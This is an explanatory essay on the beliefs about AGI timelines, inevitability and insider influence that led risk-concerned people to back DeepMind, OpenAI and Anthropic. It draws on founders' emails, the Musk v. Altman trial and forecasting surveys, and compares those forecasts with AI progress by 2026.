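# Beliefs about timelines, inevitability and influence behind early support for AI labs

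## The founders, the funders and the argument for backing a lab

Between about 2010 and 2021, people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous harm helped start, fund and staff three companies that set out to build it: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each became a frontier lab, an organisation that trains the most capable AI systems of its day. The early supporters discussed here are the founders, donors, investors, advisers and employees who got involved at least partly because they worried about AI risk.

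Four beliefs recur in what early supporters wrote and did. The first was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, was probably some way off. The second was that somebody would build it anyway, and the third was that Google might well be the one to do so if it had no rival. The fourth was that people who took the danger seriously could steer a lab from inside it. Few supporters held all four with equal confidence, and some left far more on record than others.

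### The three labs and who paid for them

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, as Hassabis recalled in a post for DeepMind. They wanted to build general-purpose AI. Funding came from the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures and from individuals including Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also advised the company. Tallinn corrected an overstated account of his role in the comments on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, writing that his fund missed the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, a 1% stake would have been worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million. A stake that small carries little voting power, so whatever influence Tallinn had must have come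 mostly through his advice.

OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015, as a nonprofit. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC), and Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who left Google to join, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) named seven other founding members and nine donors: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC's research arm. The donors had committed a total of $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, republished the announcement the same day.

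Musk proposed that OpenAI announce a $1 billion funding commitment. About three weeks before the launch he told Brockman that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google or Facebook were spending, and he promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". Both remarks appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. Musk eventually contributed $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in early 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors up to 100 times their money and raised $1 billion from Microsoft, as the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) recount in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

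A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to start a competitor, Anthropic. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led it as chief executive and president. Its team had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and on some of the best-known papers in AI safety. Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million that May. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, in which Tallinn and the Center invested again.

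Few people were involved, and several had ties to more than one lab. Musk and Thiel backed DeepMind and then OpenAI. Tallinn backed DeepMind and then Anthropic. In 2015 Altman wanted Moskovitz to be one of five people governing OpenAI, and six years later Moskovitz was funding its competitor, Anthropic. So one person's belief about labs in general often shaped what happened at two of them.

### AGI, timelines and two kinds of research

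Definitions of AGI vary, so whether a forecast came true can depend on the definition used. OpenAI did not use the abbreviation in its 2015 announcement. It wrote of "human-level AI" and, in the extreme case, of systems that reach "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". In June of that year, Altman had written to Musk about creating "the first general AI", without defining it. In 2026, AP described AGI as a better-than-human form of AI. A lab might reach human performance on most tasks years before it does so on virtually every task.

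Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Moskovitz helped fund and that gave OpenAI a large grant in 2017, preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on effects on the world, a system could in principle be transformative and still be bad at many things people do easily.

An AI timeline is someone's estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. It is more useful when it gives probabilities by date, such as a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2045. Someone who says AGI is "decades away" could mean that it has a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years or a 20% chance, and much of the case for backing a lab depends on which they mean.

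Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research, much of it called alignment research, aims to keep them from causing harm. Many supporters hoped to speed up safety work relative to capabilities work, but the two were often hard to tell apart. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on it as a way to make AI do what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT usable. *What just happened?*, a critical 2026 retrospective by a former OpenAI employee, argues that the distinction thereby "lost most of its meaning". A defender could answer that a technique can serve both purposes and still be worth having for safety. But the overlap was easy to see. In 2021, Dario Amodei described Anthropic's goal as research that would lead to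 "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

### Altman's email and the four premises

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff earned startup-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the exchange from the court file.

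With what the founders added over the next six months, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AGI.
2. If nobody else acts, Google will probably get there first, and that would be bad.
3. A new lab with better governance could hire well enough to keep up with Google.
4. People who care about the danger, on the lab's board or its staff, could keep it on course.

Therefore people who care about the danger should found, fund or join such a lab.

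In May Altman said little about how to keep the lab on course, beyond proposing a nonprofit and promising to support regulation. He added some details on 24 June. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people (he proposed Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself) would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious. The researchers' financial upside would not depend on what they built. Whoever ran the team day to day should probably not sit on the governance board. By November the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders, and Altman meant to write a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity.

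By their own account, the founders were unsure whether a newcomer could keep up. On launch day Musk told the staff that larger organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", though he added that he liked the odds. The case for the lab rested on recruitment. Altman and Brockman believed that a mission would attract people whom money alone would not, and there was some evidence for this. In February 2016 Brockman reported that one candidate was close to accepting an offer of $175,000 in salary and a $125,000 bonus, despite earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. The candidate was still worried about the pay cut, and within days Musk told Brockman to offer more.

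Altman claimed that humanity could not stop AI, but a supporter needs a stronger claim, that one more well-funded lab would not make AGI arrive much sooner. AGI may well have been certain to come eventually while its date still depended heavily on who put money and talent into it. The weak form of the inevitability claim, that AGI would come eventually, was the easiest to defend, but it does not show that joining in was harmless or that regulation was hopeless. Altman evidently thought regulation worth having, since he and Musk were discussing a public letter on the subject in June. He proposed waiting until the lab was under way before releasing it.

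By the end of the decade, staff had another reason, which did not depend on Google. Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that his team wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences. On this view, safety researchers need powerful models to study, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. This argument tacitly assumes that powerful models were inevitable. If nobody else was about to build them, then building one to study its dangers also created those dangers.

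### How timelines change the price

Suppose a new lab makes AGI arrive one year earlier. The world loses about 3% of its remaining time to prepare if AGI was 30 years away, and 20% if it was five years away. The real loss is probably larger in both cases, because safety researchers have the most relevant systems to study and the most colleagues in the last years before AGI. But the loss is still smaller when AGI is further away, so someone who thought it was decades off could see a little acceleration as a minor harm.

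If AGI is distant, concerned people also have longer to use their influence to hire, set norms, write rules and do research before anything dangerous exists. But they have longer to lose that influence too, because founders quarrel, investors sell and boards change. DeepMind was independent for about four years before Google bought it, and Musk stayed on OpenAI's board for a little over two years. If AGI was 30 years off in 2015, a supporter was betting that arrangements made that year would survive until about 2045.

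Short timelines reverse this trade-off. A board seat or a senior job is then likely to last until the important decisions are made, but each year of acceleration does more harm and a new lab has little time to catch Google. This made Musk's position awkward. By February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old, he gave DeepMind a better than 10% chance of succeeding within two or three years. Anyone with that forecast had good reason to be alarmed about DeepMind but less reason to expect a lab with a couple of dozen people to overtake it.

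So a supporter who thought acceleration would do little harm because AGI was distant, and who also expected their influence to last until AGI arrived, needed to explain what would preserve that influence.

### Who believed what

Founders, funders and staff relied on different parts of the argument.

| Group | AGI is some way off | Someone will build it anyway | Google must not be alone | Insiders can steer a lab |
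|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founders | Legg expected it early; the others are less clear | Little on record | No; they sold to Google | Yes |
| OpenAI's founders | Mixed: "hard to predict" in public, sooner in private | Yes, Altman almost without reservation | Yes, strongly; the main motive for Musk | Yes, through a nonprofit board |
| Funders worried about risk (Tallinn, Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy) | Mostly, with a real chance that it was near | Mostly assumed | Little sign of it | Yes, central |
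| Safety-minded staff, including Anthropic's later founders | Most yes, a few firmly no | Yes, often as a reason for a particular project | Seldom the stated reason | Yes, through their own research |

The entries on OpenAI's founders are the best supported, because the founders left the most documents. The entry on staff timelines relies on *What just happened?*, which is one person's memory of one lab. It describes the safety researcher Jan Leike arguing at DeepMind in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, and gives the writer's impression that almost nobody there except Legg agreed. Musk is hard to place because he was both a founder and the largest early funder, and his fear of Google is not typical of the other funders.

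Because of these differences, supporters faced different risks. A foundation that paid for a board seat and cared little whether Google won was relying almost entirely on its ability to influence the lab. A founder who mainly wanted someone other than Google to win could lose control of the new lab's direction and still consider the effort a partial success. A researcher who joined to do safety work had to consider whether that work would do more to make AI safe than to speed up its development.

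### Two tests, and what a surprise proves

Each belief can be judged on whether it proved true, given events up to December 2026, and on whether it was reasonable at the time, given the evidence the believer had or could easily have found. People assign credit and blame wrongly when they let one judgment settle the other.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and the event happens. The second forecaster thought the outcome five times as likely (0.5 divided by 0.1), so the odds shift five to one in favour of the second forecaster. Somebody who had trusted them equally should now put about 83% on the second. Somebody who had trusted the first three times as much should now favour the second by five to three, or about 63%. If the event had not happened, the odds would have shifted towards the first forecaster, but only by 1.8 to one (0.9 divided by 0.5).

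None of this refutes the 10% forecaster. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and 10% may have been the right number given what anyone knew. Only a forecaster who had called the event impossible would be wrong. A run of such misses is much more serious. Three independent ones would shift the odds by a factor of 125. But forecasts about AI are rarely independent. If a forecaster missed ten milestones because they underrated how much progress would come from larger models trained on more computing power, that is closer to one mistake than to ten.

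Beliefs about how much difference founding OpenAI made are harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The evidence on whether AGI "would have been built anyway", and when, has to be indirect, such as what other companies were planning and funding before they learned of OpenAI's results.

The test of reasonableness is hard to apply because it requires establishing what a believer could easily have found. Sometimes the record shows this directly. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name the court file conceals wrote to Musk that publishing AI openly was no cure for the safety problem and might "increase the risk to the world", and linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within minutes. Sutskever stated the worry fairly. If AI goes very quickly from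 modest to overwhelming ability, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "Open" meant everyone should share the benefits. For the time being, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. Because they had received and understood the objection, nobody can excuse their choice on the ground that no one had raised the problem, though whether their answer was good enough is a separate question.

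### The lawsuit and its emails

Much of the best evidence is public only because Musk and Altman fell out. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had not got control. Musk v. Altman reached a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and the three-week trial included hundreds of pieces of evidence, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

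On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year limit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought substantial evidence supported it, adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Jurors had to answer only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, both about the deadline (MLex, 2026, *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court*), and did not rule on the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

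The verdict therefore does not establish whether the founders made a binding promise in 2015, let alone whether they believed what they wrote to one another. Gonzalez Rogers had also told the lawyers that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so the verdict does not address the beliefs about AI danger either.

The emails also need careful handling because they are an incomplete record, and the parties selected many of them. To rebut Musk, OpenAI (2024) published a batch that December under the heading *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Its timeline starts in November 2015, six months after Altman's message about Google. Part of Musk's February 2016 email on DeepMind's chances is redacted. Phone calls and meetings, where many of the decisions were presumably made, appear only when somebody mentioned them afterwards.

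The writers were also trying to persuade each other. In May 2015 Altman wanted Musk's money and name, and Musk was already known to be afraid of AI, so a pitch built around Google suited him. That does not make the pitch insincere. OpenAI's public statement of its ideals was also meant, in part, to recruit researchers. Brockman had said that the messaging mattered mostly for its appeal to them, and Musk, reviewing the opening of the launch announcement, wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

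Later testimony has the opposite weakness, because the speakers knew how things had turned out. Altman told the jury in 2026 that he and his colleagues had not thought AGI could be "under the control of any one person". His own draft of December 2015 supports this, since he warned in it against concentrating AI "in the hands of the few". Without a document from the time, a recollection from 2026 is weak evidence of a belief held in 2015.

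No comparable lawsuit has made the files of DeepMind or Anthropic public, and little is known about the funders' private reasoning. There is also little public record of what Anthropic's founders thought at the start. Their May 2021 funding announcement contains no mention of Google and no date for AGI, and the fullest account of what Dario Amodei believed in 2018 is apparently an internal document he never released.

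## When they expected AGI to arrive

Most founders who left dated forecasts thought AGI might come soon. Three OpenAI founders wrote privately that its arrival within ten years was a serious possibility, and one DeepMind founder had settled on about 2028 before the company existed. Those who expected it later were mainly funders and their advisers, and even they gave special weight to an early arrival when deciding what to fund.

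### What the founders expected

Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and first chief scientist, has the longest record of AGI forecasts. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided that no global catastrophe halted progress. He told TIME in 2023 that the 2028 estimate was more than 20 years old. He had formed it as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The Fandom wiki page *Scenario* includes an interview, apparently from the late 2000s, in which Legg expected a boom in AI around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened".

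Few colleagues agreed with Legg. He raised AGI with job applicants at DeepMind to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". By his account, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, thought his forecast "pretty crazy" until 2023, when both began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years.

Musk gave the shortest timeline. In a February 2016 email, he estimated that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He was trying to make a small team hurry, so his estimate is weaker evidence of his beliefs than the forecast Legg repeated for two decades is of Legg's.

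Sutskever replied cautiously to Musk that morning. He wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Machines still needed to be able to learn without labelled examples, transfer skills between tasks and keep learning over a lifetime. He considered large computer clusters worth having but said they played "a less important role".

Sixteen months later he had nearly reversed this. Engineers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train neural networks, and Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. His email of 12 July 2017, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, turned this into a forecast:

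1. Breakthroughs had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so the speed of the hardware limited what researchers could discover.
2. Hardware for neural networks would probably get ten times faster every year for four or five years.
3. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would therefore use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if researchers had the right algorithm.
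4. They would find the algorithm within two to four further years of experiments at that scale.

Sutskever's July 2017 email implied that AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025, after four years and then another two to four. He wrote "in as little as" four years, so this was an early date rather than a central one. He thought the necessary hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Within three years, he expected robotics to be "completely solved", AI to prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots to be convincing. He was also asking for money, because he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible.

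Brockman gave his figure in a similar setting, on 31 January 2018, just after Musk had told his colleagues that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure. Brockman replied that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years", and that those people wanted to invest. The remark is about fundraising, but he is unlikely to have pitched a date he thought absurd. He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

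### The funders' lower bound

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He called this estimate moderately robust and was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He thought "very high uncertainty" was the only defensible position.

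He defined transformative AI more precisely than anyone at the labs had defined AGI. AI would qualify if it met any one of three conditions. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that transforms the world. It could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

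Karnofsky gave little weight to trends in computing power or to surveys, because he believed survey respondents answered off the top of their heads. He relied mainly on long discussions with three young researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic. The three researchers and others listed "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list was not obviously long, and no item clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough. Pooling the group's opinions gave a probability of 10% or more.

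He admitted that three friends were not a representative sample, but he compared the number with others he would give. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of becoming competitive with ordinary meat within 20 years.

His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the forecasting literature for Open Philanthropy that year, put 70% on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving in ten to 120 years and confidently predicted that it would not arrive within ten. He used a strict definition of HLMI, a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations after no more than six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the cost.

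These timelines look long, but the argument for funding rested on the chance that AGI would come sooner. Open Philanthropy (2017), explaining its $30 million grant to OpenAI, wrote that the cause would be "disproportionately important" if transformative AI came sooner than expected, "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner". It thought OpenAI was fairly likely in that case to have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was also willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact. So a donor could think AGI was probably 40 years away and still fund OpenAI, in return for a role there, because AGI might be only 15 years away.

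| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence |
| Feb 2016 | Musk | Probably more than 10% by 2018–19 | DeepMind creates "a deep mind" |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036 | Transformative AI |
| 2016 | Muehlhauser | 70% between 2026 and 2136 | HLMI |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | A real chance from 2021, given the algorithm; algorithm by 2023–25 | AGI, undefined |
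| Jan 2018 | Brockman | Could convince investors of 2028 or earlier | AGI, undefined |

### What other researchers expected

Nearly everyone in this table expected AGI earlier than most of their field did. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research, organisers asked how soon, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 100 chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared working to prevent evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, and thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off.

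*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is the best-known survey from the start of the period. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that matches or beats an ordinary person in most professions. Among the 170 replies, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. Among the most cited authors it was 2050, but only 29 of them replied. Response rates ran from 65% for the AGI conferences to 10% for the Greek association, so enthusiasts were heavily represented in the total.

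AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences several times with nearly the same questions. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 738 respondents to the 2022 survey had said 2060. But when asked when AI could fully automate every occupation, the 2023 respondents said 2116. The two events are logically close together, so the 69-year gap is mostly a product of wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes such framing effects and a tendency to overrepresent optimists about the field as serious weaknesses of surveys.

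Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest figures, from a panel that forecasts AI every month. In April and May 2026, panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a commercial system that beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, expected it in 2047.

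| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 invited | Most professions at a typical human's level | 2040 |
| The same, most cited authors only | 29 of 100 invited | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | Every task, unaided | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Every task, unaided | 2047 |
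| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

The central forecast date was no closer at the last survey than at the first, 13 years earlier, partly because the definitions of AGI became harder to meet. Muehlhauser had noticed in 2016 that the median forecast seemed to slip by about a year every year. He suspected that people with no real idea when a technology will arrive say ten to 50 years, because a shorter estimate looks reckless and a longer one looks overconfident.

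### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate, rather than guess, when transformative AI would arrive. She used the human brain as a reference point, or "anchor", to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

Cotra first estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, with wide uncertainty. A person who learns for a billion seconds, about 32 years, therefore uses 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations. Training would need roughly that many if machines learn as efficiently as people, and something like 10^41 if they have to repeat the whole of evolution. Cotra gave weight to these extremes and to several cases in between. She then projected how fast better algorithms would lower the requirement, how fast hardware would get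 cheaper, and how much a company or government would be willing to spend. Together, these gave a probability, for each year, that somebody could afford the training run.

In *AI Timelines*, his 2021 overview of the evidence, Karnofsky read Cotra's framework as giving more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was about 2050. Karnofsky's overall view was a little later, with more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Another Open Philanthropy report, based only on how long people had been trying to build AI and the resources they had put into it, gave 8% by 2036.

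Cotra soon revised her forecast, moving her median to about 2040 in August 2022. The blog Astral Codex Ten later ran a review of the report under the line "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". One such parameter is how fast algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two to three years. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every year cuts it 1,024-fold. That 64-fold difference equals about 15 years of falling hardware prices, if those prices halve every two and a half years. Researchers later measured halving times of less than a year for language models.

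### Whether a little acceleration was cheap

Nobody was sure that AGI was distant. Someone who was sure could reasonably treat a lost year as a minor harm, but a range of possible arrival dates changes the calculation.

Suppose a donor gives a 10% chance that AGI is ten years away and a 90% chance that it is 50 years away, which is close to what Karnofsky's lower bound allows. One year of acceleration removes a tenth of the remaining time in the first case and a fiftieth in the second. The expected loss is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%, compared with the 2% the donor would calculate from the more likely date alone. The ten-year case accounts for more than a third of that loss (1 of the 2.8 percentage points).

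The donor's reason for funding the lab makes this worse. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years. Anyone who counts the benefit of a grant mainly in those early cases also has to count the harm there, where speeding up AI by a year removes 10% of the remaining time rather than 2%. A long median timeline therefore can't show that acceleration does little harm.

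A defender of early support can reply that influence over a lab also matters much more if AGI comes early, so the larger benefit may still outweigh the larger harm. That is a legitimate reply, but it makes the whole case depend on influence. A defender can also reply that a push in 2016 would not bring a distant date forward by a full year, because competitors would have found the same results long before 2050. That is plausible if AGI comes late, but it doesn't help if AGI comes early, because a few well-funded labs would then be doing most of the research.

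The funders seem not to have publicly estimated how much their money might speed up OpenAI's work. On its 2017 grant page, Open Philanthropy listed the benefits it hoped for from its $30 million and acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, but it gave no such estimate.

OpenAI's founders could hardly have relied on the argument. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever planned to go faster. He wanted the best AI results each year, an "overwhelming hardware advantage" and enough capital for "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". If he believed his own dates, speeding up by a year would have removed between an eighth and a sixth of the time left before AGI. His case depended on the claim that OpenAI would handle AGI better than whoever else would get there.

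### Whether there was time to build influence

Supporters also expected distant AGI to give them time to build influence, but their money bought access for only a few years at a time. Open Philanthropy's grant lasted three years. If Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years is spread evenly over that period, the chance of it arriving during the grant was 1.5%. Almost all of the grant's value therefore had to come from renewals, friendships, reputation and any habits the lab kept afterwards.

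Open Philanthropy wrote that it was very hard to predict or plan ten or more years ahead, and that working closely with OpenAI would put it in a better position to react to whatever happened. This is a sound reason to prefer a flexible position over a fixed plan, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy would still have that position in ten years.

For people who expected AGI soon, even a short delay in giving up control of a lab could matter, and this became an issue in OpenAI's dispute over control in September 2017. Musk wanted initial control of a new for-profit company and promised that this would "change quickly". His colleagues wanted an ironclad guarantee that no one person would control the company after the first two or three years. By Sutskever's timeline, AGI could arrive soon after that, so a promise kept a few years late would be worthless. He and Brockman then admitted in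 an email that they had nearly let the matter go because they had been thinking about their financial returns two or three years out. They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

Someone who expects AGI in six years has strong reason to settle who controls it at the start, but the founders only partly did so. The eleven years from OpenAI's launch to December 2026 are longer than either Musk or Sutskever had expected AGI to take, and much shorter than most survey medians.

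### AI in 2026 against the forecasts

By the autumn of 2026, AI had passed several milestones that forecasters had placed decades away. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by September. That month OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation offers $1 million each, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Yet Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment.

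Whether this counts as AGI depends on whose definition a reader uses.

Karnofsky's transformative AI has not arrived. AI cannot yet do most of the jobs of 2016 unaided, and there is nothing like an industrial revolution in the economic figures. The research clause is the closest to being met, because AI now does some mathematical research at the highest level, but the clause covers all the work behind a world-changing technology, which involves much more than proofs.

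HLMI has not arrived either, as Müller and Bostrom or Muehlhauser define it. Most professions include some physical work, and robots cannot do most of that work. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, and he was right. The 2026 expert panel's stricter definition of AGI excludes physical work but covers every other occupation, and AI does not yet meet it.

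Legg's definition is the easiest to meet. He now separates "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which covers everything the best human minds can do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind. A system would count as minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of typical human tasks and teams of testers with complete access then found no weak point in months of trying. In early May 2026, the best model that the evaluation group METR had measured could do software tasks that take an expert about three hours, but it succeeded only 80% of the time, so testers with months to look would find failures.

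Legg's forecast is still open, and it looks better than any other from the period. AGI did not arrive by 2018, which is consistent with the 10% chance he gave it. His forecast has also benefited somewhat from the definition of AGI, since "human-level" in 2011 sounded more demanding than "minimal" does now. He had expected an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all mostly learned. That came a little late, in 2022, with DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images, chat and move a robot arm.

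AI advanced in the direction Sutskever predicted, but more slowly. He set several milestones for July 2020, and GPT-3 arguably met the one for chatbots weeks before the deadline. AI reached the top of programming contests about five years late and began solving famous open problems in mathematics about six years late. Nobody has completely solved robotics. His window for AGI ended in 2025, and the leading companies have spent many times $10 billion on hardware. The two or three years Musk gave DeepMind ended in 2019, but his forecast allowed a failure rate of up to 90%, so one failure cannot refute it.

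Karnofsky gave a lower bound on the probability for the period up to 2036. The true probability may well be much higher, and he worded his estimate to allow for that.

### What later reviews found

Reviews of more recent forecasts reach a similar conclusion. Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of actual progress. Nearly everyone had underestimated the pace, superforecasters and the public more than AI experts. Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress somewhat too soon, and what they predicted within six months took six to 18. In a December 2024 survey, researchers at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem. Todd has some interest in the conclusion that progress beat expectations, because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also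 published his own misses, including the 7% chance he had given AI of achieving the mathematics result by the end of 2027.

Coding forecasts were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter soon after the survey closed.

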